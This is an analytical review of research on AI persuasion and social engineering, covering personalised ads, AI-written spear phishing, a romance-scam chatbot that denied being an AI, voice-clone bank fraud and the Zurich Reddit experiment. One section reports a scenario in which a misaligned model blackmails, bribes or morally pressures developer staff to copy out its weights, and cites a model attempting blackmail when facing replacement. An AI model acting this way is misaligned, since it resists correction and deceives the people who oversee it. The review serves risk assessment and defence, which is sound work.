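An attacker doesn't need the target to fill in a questionnaire, because algorithms can estimate personality from traces such as Facebook likes and posts. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can use such a profile to persuade. They ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, and in most of them they asked whether people preferred a message written for their own personality or values. For example, they compared how extraverts and quieter people rated an iPhone advertisement written for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

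Most of these comparisons set a matching message against a mismatched one, so they don't show whether either would beat a good generic message. In the last experiment, which addressed this, Matz and colleagues invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and 297 gave usable answers. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for trainers, based on that person's most extreme trait. Participants said what they would pay but didn't buy anything. Those who saw the personal advertisement for Rome first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For the trainers, the difference was about $5 and not significant.

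One trait, agreeableness, never predicted which message people preferred. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may respond more to persuasion of any kind. If so, a manipulator could use agreeableness to choose a victim, but not to decide which message to send them.

The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT. When the researchers gave it a full profile with several traits, it wrote a sentence for each in turn, so they used a single trait instead. Current models can probably combine traits better, but this experiment doesn't show how much that would add.

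*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to personality. Knowing about the technique doesn't seem to protect people much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of pop-up warnings, in which the matched advertisements kept an advantage. In one of the iPhone experiments, telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no significant difference either.

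### Adapting during the conversation

A model learns about the other person from every reply in a conversation. This makes the value of a profile harder to measure, because the model can also adapt to people in the comparison group, whose profiles it doesn't have.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in their 2025 experiments on political issues. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In another, they trained models on conversations labelled with these answers and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model used all this information to choose the most persuasive of several draft replies. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (0.22–0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method in any study added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on information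 added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The gain from the profile is real but small, about a twentieth of the original effect. However, the models in the comparison group could still answer each person's objections, and within a few messages they may have learned most of what the profile would have told them. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Adapting to each person may account for some of that difference, but people in the conversations also read more and spent longer on the subject.

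Lin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation in their Polish election experiment. In the standard condition, the model had information on each voter's preferred candidate, how likely they were to vote, and which issue mattered most to them and why. In a separate condition, the researchers told the model to ignore this information. It could briefly acknowledge what the person had written, but then had to return to points for a general audience without adjusting its tone or content.

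The gap between voters who heard opposite sides was 9.9 points with personalisation and about 1.6 points smaller without it (95% interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger). The best estimate is that personalisation contributed modestly to the effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it contributed nothing or more than half.

Personalisation seemed to matter more for whether people would vote. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two main candidates, those who talked with the standard model arguing for him ended 4.4 points more likely to vote than those who heard the case for the other, Karol Nawrocki. Without personalisation, this advantage was 5.2 points smaller (1.0–9.4), so it disappeared. Nawrocki's supporters showed no similar drop, but the standard model hadn't made them more likely to vote in the first place. Lin and colleagues made many comparisons,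 so this one may be a chance finding. Still, it is a reason not to assume that personalisation matters as little for actions as for opinions.

#### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

People also reveal things they don't type. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In each of four conversations, the model argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

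Before they knew, they rated the model with the measurements 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's side when it had the measurements (0.06–1.07). Their opinions moved at least one point towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

These are large differences for a personalisation experiment, but they don't show that the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly. The researchers added the measurements and the instructions together, so either could be responsible. The instructions also changed how the model wrote. About 68% of its replies contained a question when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't. The more assertive style may have persuaded people. A model that received somebody else's heart rate might have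 done just as well. With only 24 participants, the true effect could also be far smaller than the estimate.

If the result holds up, heart rate might help an attacker choose the moment when a person is least able to resist. A profile can't supply that timing, though details such as personality and age help the attacker choose a message.

### A person's history and relationships

None of these experiments tested what a model could do with detailed information about someone's life, such as that the administrator had argued with a colleague last week, that her manager was on leave, or that she was worried about a parent's medical bills. The models had only facts that millions of people share, answers that participants had just given to a researcher, or a participant's pulse.

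Knowing that someone is 45 and votes for a certain party may help a model choose between two arguments about NATO, but knowing her manager's name and the subject of this morning's meeting lets it make a false request look genuine and shows what she has at stake. The small gains from demographic data are therefore poor evidence that personal details like these would add little, though they don't suggest that the details would add a lot.

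The evidence has this gap because participants from online panels are usually anonymous to researchers, who would have to investigate their private lives and then deceive them about people they knew to test this kind of influence. An attacker has no such scruples and can spend days preparing for a single target. A chatbot that someone has used for months may already have much of this personal information in its conversation history.

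### Whether officials and experts resist better

Most people in these experiments were ordinary adults from online panels. An attacker may instead target a minister, a judge or an engineer. Such people may be harder to influence because they often know the subject well, have taken a public position on it, and have staff who screen their messages.

The evidence suggests that knowledge and firm opinions protect people only partly. Knowing more about the issue only somewhat reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders in the British experiments, and in Massachusetts even strong opponents of legalising psychedelics shifted their views. On the topics where opinions were strongest, Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4 with personal data, but their estimate of 64% higher odds, with an interval from 15% lower to 216% higher, is too imprecise to show that people resisted persuasion.

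Expertise also tends to be narrow. A legislator who could refute a weak argument about farm subsidies may be no better than anyone else at recognising a fake request from the IT department. Public office adds other weaknesses, because attackers can tailor messages to an official's votes and speeches, and officials are expected to read letters from strangers.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether US state legislators replied as often to AI-written emails as to human-written ones. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and gave these as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. They then sent about 35,000 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to 7,200 legislators. In their account for Brookings, they reported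 that reply rates differed by only 2% overall and not at all on three of the six issues.

Legislators' offices evidently treated the two kinds of letter similarly, even though GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. This is good evidence that an AI-written letter can get through to an official's office. It isn't evidence about how well officials resist persuasion, because the experiment had no comparable group of ordinary people and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

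### Getting a reply and changing a decision

Kreps and Kriner used replies as a stand-in for how responsive legislators are to their constituents' concerns. But a reply doesn't show that the letter influenced a decision. An assistant may have written the reply without the legislator seeing the letter, or the legislator may have read the letter, replied politely and voted as planned.

Equal reply rates also don't mean that the letters had an equal effect on votes. If 15% of legislators answer any courteous letter, the students' letters and the AI's would both get replies from 15%, however many votes they had changed. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would also need a group of legislators who received no letter, and would have to compare the groups' recorded votes.

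An official can also change a decision without finding any argument persuasive. Legislators reasonably treat letters as evidence of what voters want. If one person uses a model to send 500 letters in different names, a legislator may conclude that the district has turned against a bill and vote against it. The legislator's reasoning could be sound, and skill in debate would not help, because the deception is about who wrote the letters. An experiment that measures how far one conversation shifts someone's opinion of the bill would not measure this effect.

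For some attackers, though, a reply alone is useful. It confirms that the address works, shows how the office writes, and starts a conversation, so the attacker can ask for more in the next message.

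## Social engineering, where one person's action is enough

Social engineering means getting a person to give access, information or money by deceiving or pressuring them. For example, once an official's office has answered one message, an attacker can send another asking someone there to open an attachment or log in to a website. The target may not have to change any opinion to do so.

Suppose the hospital's database administrator gets an email that seems to come from the IT department, asking her to log in to a new system by Friday. She already thinks, rightly, that she should cooperate with IT, so the email only has to mislead her about who sent it. If she logs in, the attacker gets her password, even though a survey before and after might find no change in her views on data security.

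In most persuasion experiments, participants talk with a stranger or a chatbot that has no authority over them. An attacker can pose as a manager, a bank or a friend and exploit the target's trust in them. Persuading one voter rarely decides an election, but an attacker may need to deceive only one person, such as a hospital administrator whose password could expose every patient's records.

### Phishing emails written for one recipient

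Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to get people to click a link, enter a password or download malicious software. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested whether AI could do this without human help. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering $5 and telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. A tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, from which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25 and counted how many clicked the link:

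| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, but the groups were small. For 54% of 25 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 73%, so either could be much better than the other. The gap between the AI's emails and the spam is too large to explain by chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the spam also differed in subject and style. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to apply for research jobs, and it did as well as the AI's individual messages. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work so well on a more varied group.

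*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, which would make the click rates too low. On the other hand, people who have signed up to receive emails may be unusually willing to open them. Nobody in the experiment had to give up a password, so the click rates measure only the first step of an attack.

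In a similar experiment a year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), 30–44% of people clicked on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% clicked on emails designed by experts. The gap seems to have closed quickly, though partly because the experts' emails did worse in the later experiment. The 2023 paper also reports that the same cues that put some people off an email draw others in, which is a reason to expect tailoring to help.

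*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures from a much larger experiment, in which 7,741 employees of a German university received simulated phishing emails. Given only an email address, a set of small language models looked for public information about the person, summarised it and wrote a message. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees got a generic email, written either by a person or by GPT-4o. The ranges in the table cover three groups of employees, with small, medium and large amounts of public information about them.

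| Email | Clicked, among staff with public information | Clicked, among staff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | – |
| Personalised by language models | 10.0% | – |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 5.6–7.6% | 3.2% |
| Generic, written by a person | 3.3–6.1% | 4.0% |

In Czybik and colleagues' study, personalisation by language models raised the click rate by about 70% among staff with public information about them, from an average of about 6% for generic emails to 10.0%. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%, but most of the generic emails behind the 3.9% figure went to people without public information, for whom the models could not personalise emails.

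The person still did more than twice as well as the models. The models were free, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and far weaker than the best available, so 10% is probably a low estimate of what AI can now achieve. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. It let the emails bypass its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

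Employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3%, compared with over 12% in the other two groups. Czybik and colleagues found that their models used fewer specific details in the emails when they had more material. A stronger model might not have this problem, so officials may still be vulnerable when much about them is public.

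*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers received 268 emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked. This is far below the 54% in the university experiment, but it doesn't show that older people are harder to deceive, because these emails came from templates and used no research on the recipient, and the experiment had no younger group for comparison. It also had no human-written emails to compare with the AI-written ones.

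### Which employees click

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. As part of an ordinary training programme, the organisation sent them a simulated phishing email each month for eight months, so the results are about how employees respond to phishing in general, not about AI.

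The click rate depended heavily on the email's subject. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made little difference by comparison. The hospital showed some employees a lesson whenever they clicked, and they clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than employees who got no lesson. An attacker can easily cancel out that benefit by picking a better subject.

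Because each employee received several emails, the experiment also gives some idea of how much people differ. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times, and one person had clicked every time.

If every employee had been equally likely to click on any given email, the average rates imply that about 65% would have clicked at least once and about 1% at least four times. In fact, more employees never clicked, and more clicked repeatedly, than this would predict. Some employees are evidently easier to catch than others, though some of those who clicked repeatedly may just read more of their email. Still, most of the workforce clicked at some point.

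### A week of conversation with a false friend

A phishing email has to persuade its target in a few lines, whereas criminals who commit romance fraud spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text before they ask for money, usually for a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could build the victim's trust.

The study's 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, believing both to be human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors and delays and denied being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants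 also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

With so few people, the size of the AI's advantage is very uncertain. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out, and the human partners lacked a professional scammer's experience. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may just have found the productivity app more useful. Still, after only a week, about ten people installed software at the request of someone who did not exist, and an attacker could make the same request of a hospital employee.

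Real scammers also choose whom to pursue. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. These insiders described dropping targets who had little money, replied slowly or kept expressing doubts, and concentrating on people who seemed lonely and trusting. The people scammers keep talking to may therefore be much more likely to comply than ordinary volunteers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish, and experienced criminals still took over when it was time to get the money.

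Research on cloned voices is further from measuring what people would do. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people from a paid panel listened to the openings of simulated scam calls, knowing that some of the voices were synthetic. The recordings contained no request for them to act on, so a study like this can show whether people recognise an artificial voice, but not whether they would do what it asked. An employee who would spot a fake voice in a listening test might not think to question it when her manager seems to be calling about an emergency.

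### One employee or any of 300

Suppose an attacker sends a message to a hospital's 300 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing a password. The chance that at least one employee does so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and on average three will. The chance that a specific employee, such as the database administrator, does so is still 1%.

If access to any employee's account is enough, the attack will almost certainly succeed. Halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% would only lower the chance of success to 78%. To get that chance below 5%, the hospital would need a rate below about one in 5,800.

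Real employees differ from one another and talk to each other. In each row of the table, the message would succeed with 1% of its readers on average.

| Situation | Chance that at least one of the 300 yields | Chance for the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone yields 1% of the time | 95% | 1% |
| 30 people yield 10% of the time, the rest never | 96% | 10% or 0% |
| Three people always yield, the rest never | 100% | 100% or 0% |
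| Everyone yields 1% of the time, but the hospital blocks the message after 30 people have read it | 26% | 1% if she is among the 30, otherwise 0% |
| One message in ten fools 10% of staff, the others fool nobody | 10% | 1% |

If average susceptibility stays the same, differences between employees can only raise the chance that at least one of them yields. The increase is small, so the hospital could plan for an attack without knowing which employees are most susceptible. The same differences make repeated attempts on one person less useful.

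Warnings help more, because if someone recognises the message early and the hospital blocks it, most employees never have to make a decision. But this protects the administrator only when the attacker also writes to her colleagues, since otherwise nobody else can recognise the message.

The last row describes a shared weakness. Employees at the same workplace may all find the same message believable, such as one about a change to their holidays. Their responses are then correlated, so the simple calculation overestimates the chance that any one message fools at least one of them. An attacker can still try different messages until one works.

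### Impersonations of executives and officials

In 2026, fraudsters deceived the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They posed as Intesa's chief executive on WhatsApp and then used AI to clone a well-known lawyer's voice, according to PCWPlus' *Közel 100 millió dollárt csaltak ki Olaszország egyik vezető bankjából*, which summarises a Reuters story based on two sources. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman believed the request was genuine and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. The fraudsters took about €95 million, and the bank has not recovered €42 million of it, according to Geekweek's *AI okradła bank na 95 mln euro*.

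The chairman presumably already thought he should follow instructions from the head of the group. The fraudsters only had to convince him that this instruction came from the head, and the cloned voice would have made that more believable. A study of how far AI can shift bankers' opinions would not have predicted this.

In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, according to *Deepfake voice* by the security company Avatier. The senders wanted to build rapport with their targets and then get into their personal accounts. Avatier doesn't report whether any of these attempts worked. In November 2026, WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* reported that US prosecutors had charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives.

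These cases are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because a fraud that costs a bank millions is more likely to make the news than a call that someone hangs up on. In the Fideuram case, people also chose the target and carried out the plan, so the case shows that AI can help someone deceive a chosen person, but not that a model could have done it alone.

### A model that presses its developer's staff

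*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of an attack by an AI acting on its own. In this scenario, an AI company uses one of its own models internally, and the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers don't share. To escape their control, it might try to have its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copied to an outside server. If it couldn't break through the company's computer security, it might try to get an employee to help.

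Dassanayake and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The model might learn something compromising about an employee and threaten to reveal it, or promise an ambitious one a large reward. It might convince someone that it deserves moral consideration and that confining it is wrong, so that the person helps it in good faith. Or, after months of useful safety research, it might ask for wider access to speed up the work and treat each objection as a delay that causes deaths.

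This scenario is hypothetical. Dassanayake and colleagues thought the models of 2025 probably could not carry out such a campaign, and they say nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people in order to disable oversight or steal its own weights. They expect such attacks to become likely to succeed within a few years unless companies prepare. Part of their evidence is that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. This is evidence that a model might try blackmail, but it doesn't show whether the attempt would work, because no real employee had to decide whether to give in.

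The scenario still helps show what persuasion studies leave out. A study that measures agreement with a policy doesn't test threats or bribes. The model would also have advantages over an outside attacker, since it would talk to many employees every day and could learn a lot about each of them. How much this helped would depend on how many employees could give the model what it needs, and perhaps only two or three could copy the weights.

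Dassanayake and colleagues propose that developers address this threat separately in their safety cases, for example by showing that a model succeeds in less than 0.1% of attempts on each test task. They also suggest monitoring conversations between models and staff, limiting what models can tell employees, and training employees to resist manipulation.

### When procedures make a mistake harmless

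A security officer might reply that none of this matters much in a well-run hospital, because influencing a person does not by itself cause harm. If the administrator types her password into a fake page, the attacker may still need a code from her phone. If she asks for a large transfer, a colleague may have to approve it.

An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment had recently fallen for a real scam, but his bank refused the payment. Czybik and colleagues regard technical safeguards as the most reliable defence against phishing, because some people will always click. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity, giving each account access only to what its owner needs, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely between systems. Avatier advises confirming sensitive requests through a contact method the employee already knows, even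 if the voice sounds familiar.

Requiring two people to approve every request can be very effective. Suppose the hospital's 300 employees work in 150 pairs, and an attacker must deceive both members of a pair. If each person yields 1% of the time, independently, the chance of deceiving both is one in 10,000. The rule then lowers the chance that the attack succeeds with at least one pair from 95% to about 1.5%.

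This depends heavily on the second person checking independently. If a request that fools one person also fools their partner half the time, the attacker deceives both members of a pair 0.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one success is about 53%. People may also approve a request because a colleague already has, and then the rule adds almost no protection.

In the Fideuram fraud, the chairman had to instruct his finance department to move the money. That extra step did not stop the fraud because the instruction really did come from him, so a check on who had sent it would have found nothing wrong. Someone would have had to call Intesa's chief executive and ask whether the original request was real.

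Procedures also can't cover every act an attacker might want. A legislator can change their vote without a colleague's approval, and an employee can reveal a secret in a single sentence. A person who meets a false friend online may have no one but their bank to stop them from sending money. A persuasive enough model may also convince an employee that the situation is urgent enough to skip the check.

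Good procedures, where they exist, are a reason to think a hospital can safely use or withstand a model, even if the model can manipulate its staff. They are not evidence that the model lacks that ability. The same model may also reach a smaller clinic where one person can export the whole database without asking anyone.

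## Does a small average show that a model is unable to influence people dangerously?

A small average effect doesn't amount to an inability argument by itself. A developer who wants to get from one to the other has to assume several more things, and usually leaves them unstated. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model moved participants only slightly on average.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability to influence people.
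3. Individual effects lie close to the average.
4. The participants resemble the people at risk.
5. A survey answer stands in for the act that matters.
6. Serious harm requires moving many people.

Therefore, the model lacks dangerous influence.

The argument doesn't need all six premises for every threat. It depends heavily on individual effects being close to the average when influencing one person is enough to cause harm. If harm requires influencing many people, it hardly matters whether a few of them are influenced much more than the rest.

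### Averages that are no longer small

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a small average effect. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used one of two chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

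A developer could quote the first figure as evidence that a model can't influence people dangerously, but the second came from the same experiment. An economic policy may not come up often when people are asking for recipes or help with emails. The 1-point effect is good evidence about a chatbot that has to wait for the topic to come up, but weak evidence of what a model can do once it has someone's full attention.

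Other recent averages aren't small either. In the British experiments, AI moved people by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, more than elite debaters did. So for many current models, the argument's first premise, that the average effect is small, is false.

A developer can still say that a new model is no more persuasive than the last one, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro. If the last model did little damage, an equally persuasive successor probably won't do much more, provided people use it in similar ways. This is a reasonable argument about added risk, but it doesn't show that the new model is unable to influence people dangerously, because both models could be very persuasive.

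### Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test. Without enough of it, a low score may reflect a poor prompt or a refusal. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other models promoted them effectively. Refusal is a useful safeguard while it holds, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would be bad at promoting conspiracy theories if someone got around it.

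Developers can reply that they already tell their models to manipulate people in tests, and that more instructions seem to add little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful choice. In decisions about emotional problems, 42.3% of choices shifted in a harmful direction, compared with 41.5% when the model was also given a list of established psychological tactics. Google DeepMind's policy experiments likewise found no significant difference between a model told to manipulate and one given only the goal.

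Prompts are only one way to improve performance, though. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in the 2025 experiments with 19 models, training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than its size. An attacker can also lie about who is writing, research the target, and send only the best of many drafts. Most evaluators do none of this, partly because some of it would be unethical.

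#### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did all three, on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view shifts can award the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short write-up, reports that AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

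For each post, the system wrote 16 draft replies, and a language model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before an account posted it. For some posts, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For others, the drafts came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had previously earned deltas.

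| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% (13–25%) |
| AI, generic | 17% (12–23%) |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human | 3% (2–3%) |

Fewer than 1% of the forum's regular commenters had a success rate as high as that of the personalised replies. Guessing people's demographics seems to have added almost nothing to that rate, which fits the small gains from demographic data in other experiments.

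*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses the experiment to argue that ordinary tests understate what models can do. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters judged arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers, while AI replies on the live forum reached about the 98th.

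The comparison is suggestive but rough. The Zurich team also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and posted only the best of 16 drafts. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such judgements rarely match how much a message changes people's minds. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

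The Zurich results have problems too. The team compared its replies with whatever people posted on the forum, not with human replies randomly assigned to the same posts. It also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI's success rates are too high. Everyone on the forum had asked to hear opposing arguments, and they gave up nothing by awarding a delta.

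The experiment had serious ethical failings. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. The university argued that the risks to users were minimal.

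The university's ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit made legal demands, and the team decided not to publish. Swissinfo reported that an official was concerned that profiling users might have broken data protection law.

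An ethical evaluator can't repeat the Zurich experiment, so legitimate tests will usually leave out some of what an attacker would do. It's unclear how much this affects their results. The Zurich team didn't randomly assign the false identities, so nobody knows whether posing as a rape victim made a reply more persuasive or only made the experiment more harmful to the people who read it.

### From the average to the individual

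The 59 experiments on campaign advertisements are the best reason to think that the effect on each person is close to the average. But they compared averages for large groups, and an average can be small even if the advertisements influenced a few people strongly.

Which people a conversation with AI affects most may also depend on the outcome researchers measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the effects on attitudes came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing it came mainly from people who did. An average over everyone understates the effect on the more responsive group.

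These are group averages too, and nobody has shown that a model influences a few individuals enormously. But in a safety case, the developer has to support the assumption that effects are similar across people. A lack of evidence for large differences doesn't support that assumption if the study was too small to find them.

### Who takes part

Paid participants might be easier to persuade than the people an attacker would target. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, suggests that people who agree to discuss a political issue with an AI may not hold their views very strongly. Chen and colleagues compared chat transcripts and found that people from a paid panel were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had clicked on an advertisement. If paid participants are easier to persuade, a small effect on them would be reassuring, because the effect on other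 people should be even smaller.

That reasoning is plausible for a senior official with firm opinions, but it fails for people whom researchers deliberately leave out of their studies, such as users in a mental health crisis. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness.

The panel's average could overstate or understate how easily the hospital's database administrator would be influenced. She may be more careful than a typical panel member because her job involves protecting data, or more likely to comply because it also involves answering requests that look like the attacker's. A developer who claims that the panel is at least as easy to influence as she is would need some evidence about people who do her kind of work.

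### From answers to acts

People who support a cause are generally more likely to act in support of it than people who oppose it, so changes in opinion seem a reasonable guide to changes in behaviour. If a model's effects on opinion and behaviour rose and fell together, a model that barely changed opinions would probably have little effect on behaviour.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested this with 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions not to reveal this aim. Only people who entered their name and email address and completed the process counted as having signed.

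Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The second experiment compared eight strategies, such as stirring up emotion, helping people plan when they would act, and giving them facts about the issue. The correlation across these was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

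Each of the eight strategies raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator who measured only opinions could therefore have found almost no effect from a strategy that raised signing by at least 16 points.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The most effective strategy let the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation. Most of the people the model persuaded to sign already supported the petition, so it mainly got willing people to act. The administrator's situation is more like this than like a debate, because she is already willing to help the IT department.

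The evidence that opinions and acts are unrelated is weaker than the evidence that both can change. With 15 data points, the correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight data points, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. A moderate link is still possible, and it would have been hard to detect because the strategies had such similar effects on signing. Signing a petition also takes little time or effort, and the researchers leave open whether the results would extend to acts with higher stakes.

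Sabour and colleagues' experiment seems at first to come closer to a harmful act. Each of its 233 participants considered three situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or handling a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one suitable option and three that were harmful in some way, such as a product that didn't exist. In the emotional situations, participants shifted toward harmful options in 12.8% of cases with a neutral assistant and about 42% with manipulative ones. In the financial situations, the rate with manipulative assistants was about 60%. The paper gives two different rates for the neutral assistant there, 28.3% and 35.8%.

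Most participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful, but nobody bought anything or faced any consequences. Participants rated options for an imaginary user, and the researchers counted each participant's highest-rated option as their choice. The effects were large, but they come from survey answers about a product that didn't exist, so they can't show that people would have spent their own money. What people say in a survey can differ from what they do, which weakens alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

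### The sceptics' case from the real world

The last premise is that serious harm requires moving many people. This is close to true of some threats, and persuading an electorate is the clearest example. Several writers argue that AI isn't persuading electorates, even though it performs well in persuasion experiments.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is the easy part. A campaign must first get people's attention, which experiments pay for. Kalla similarly concludes from the eight-week experiment that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy.

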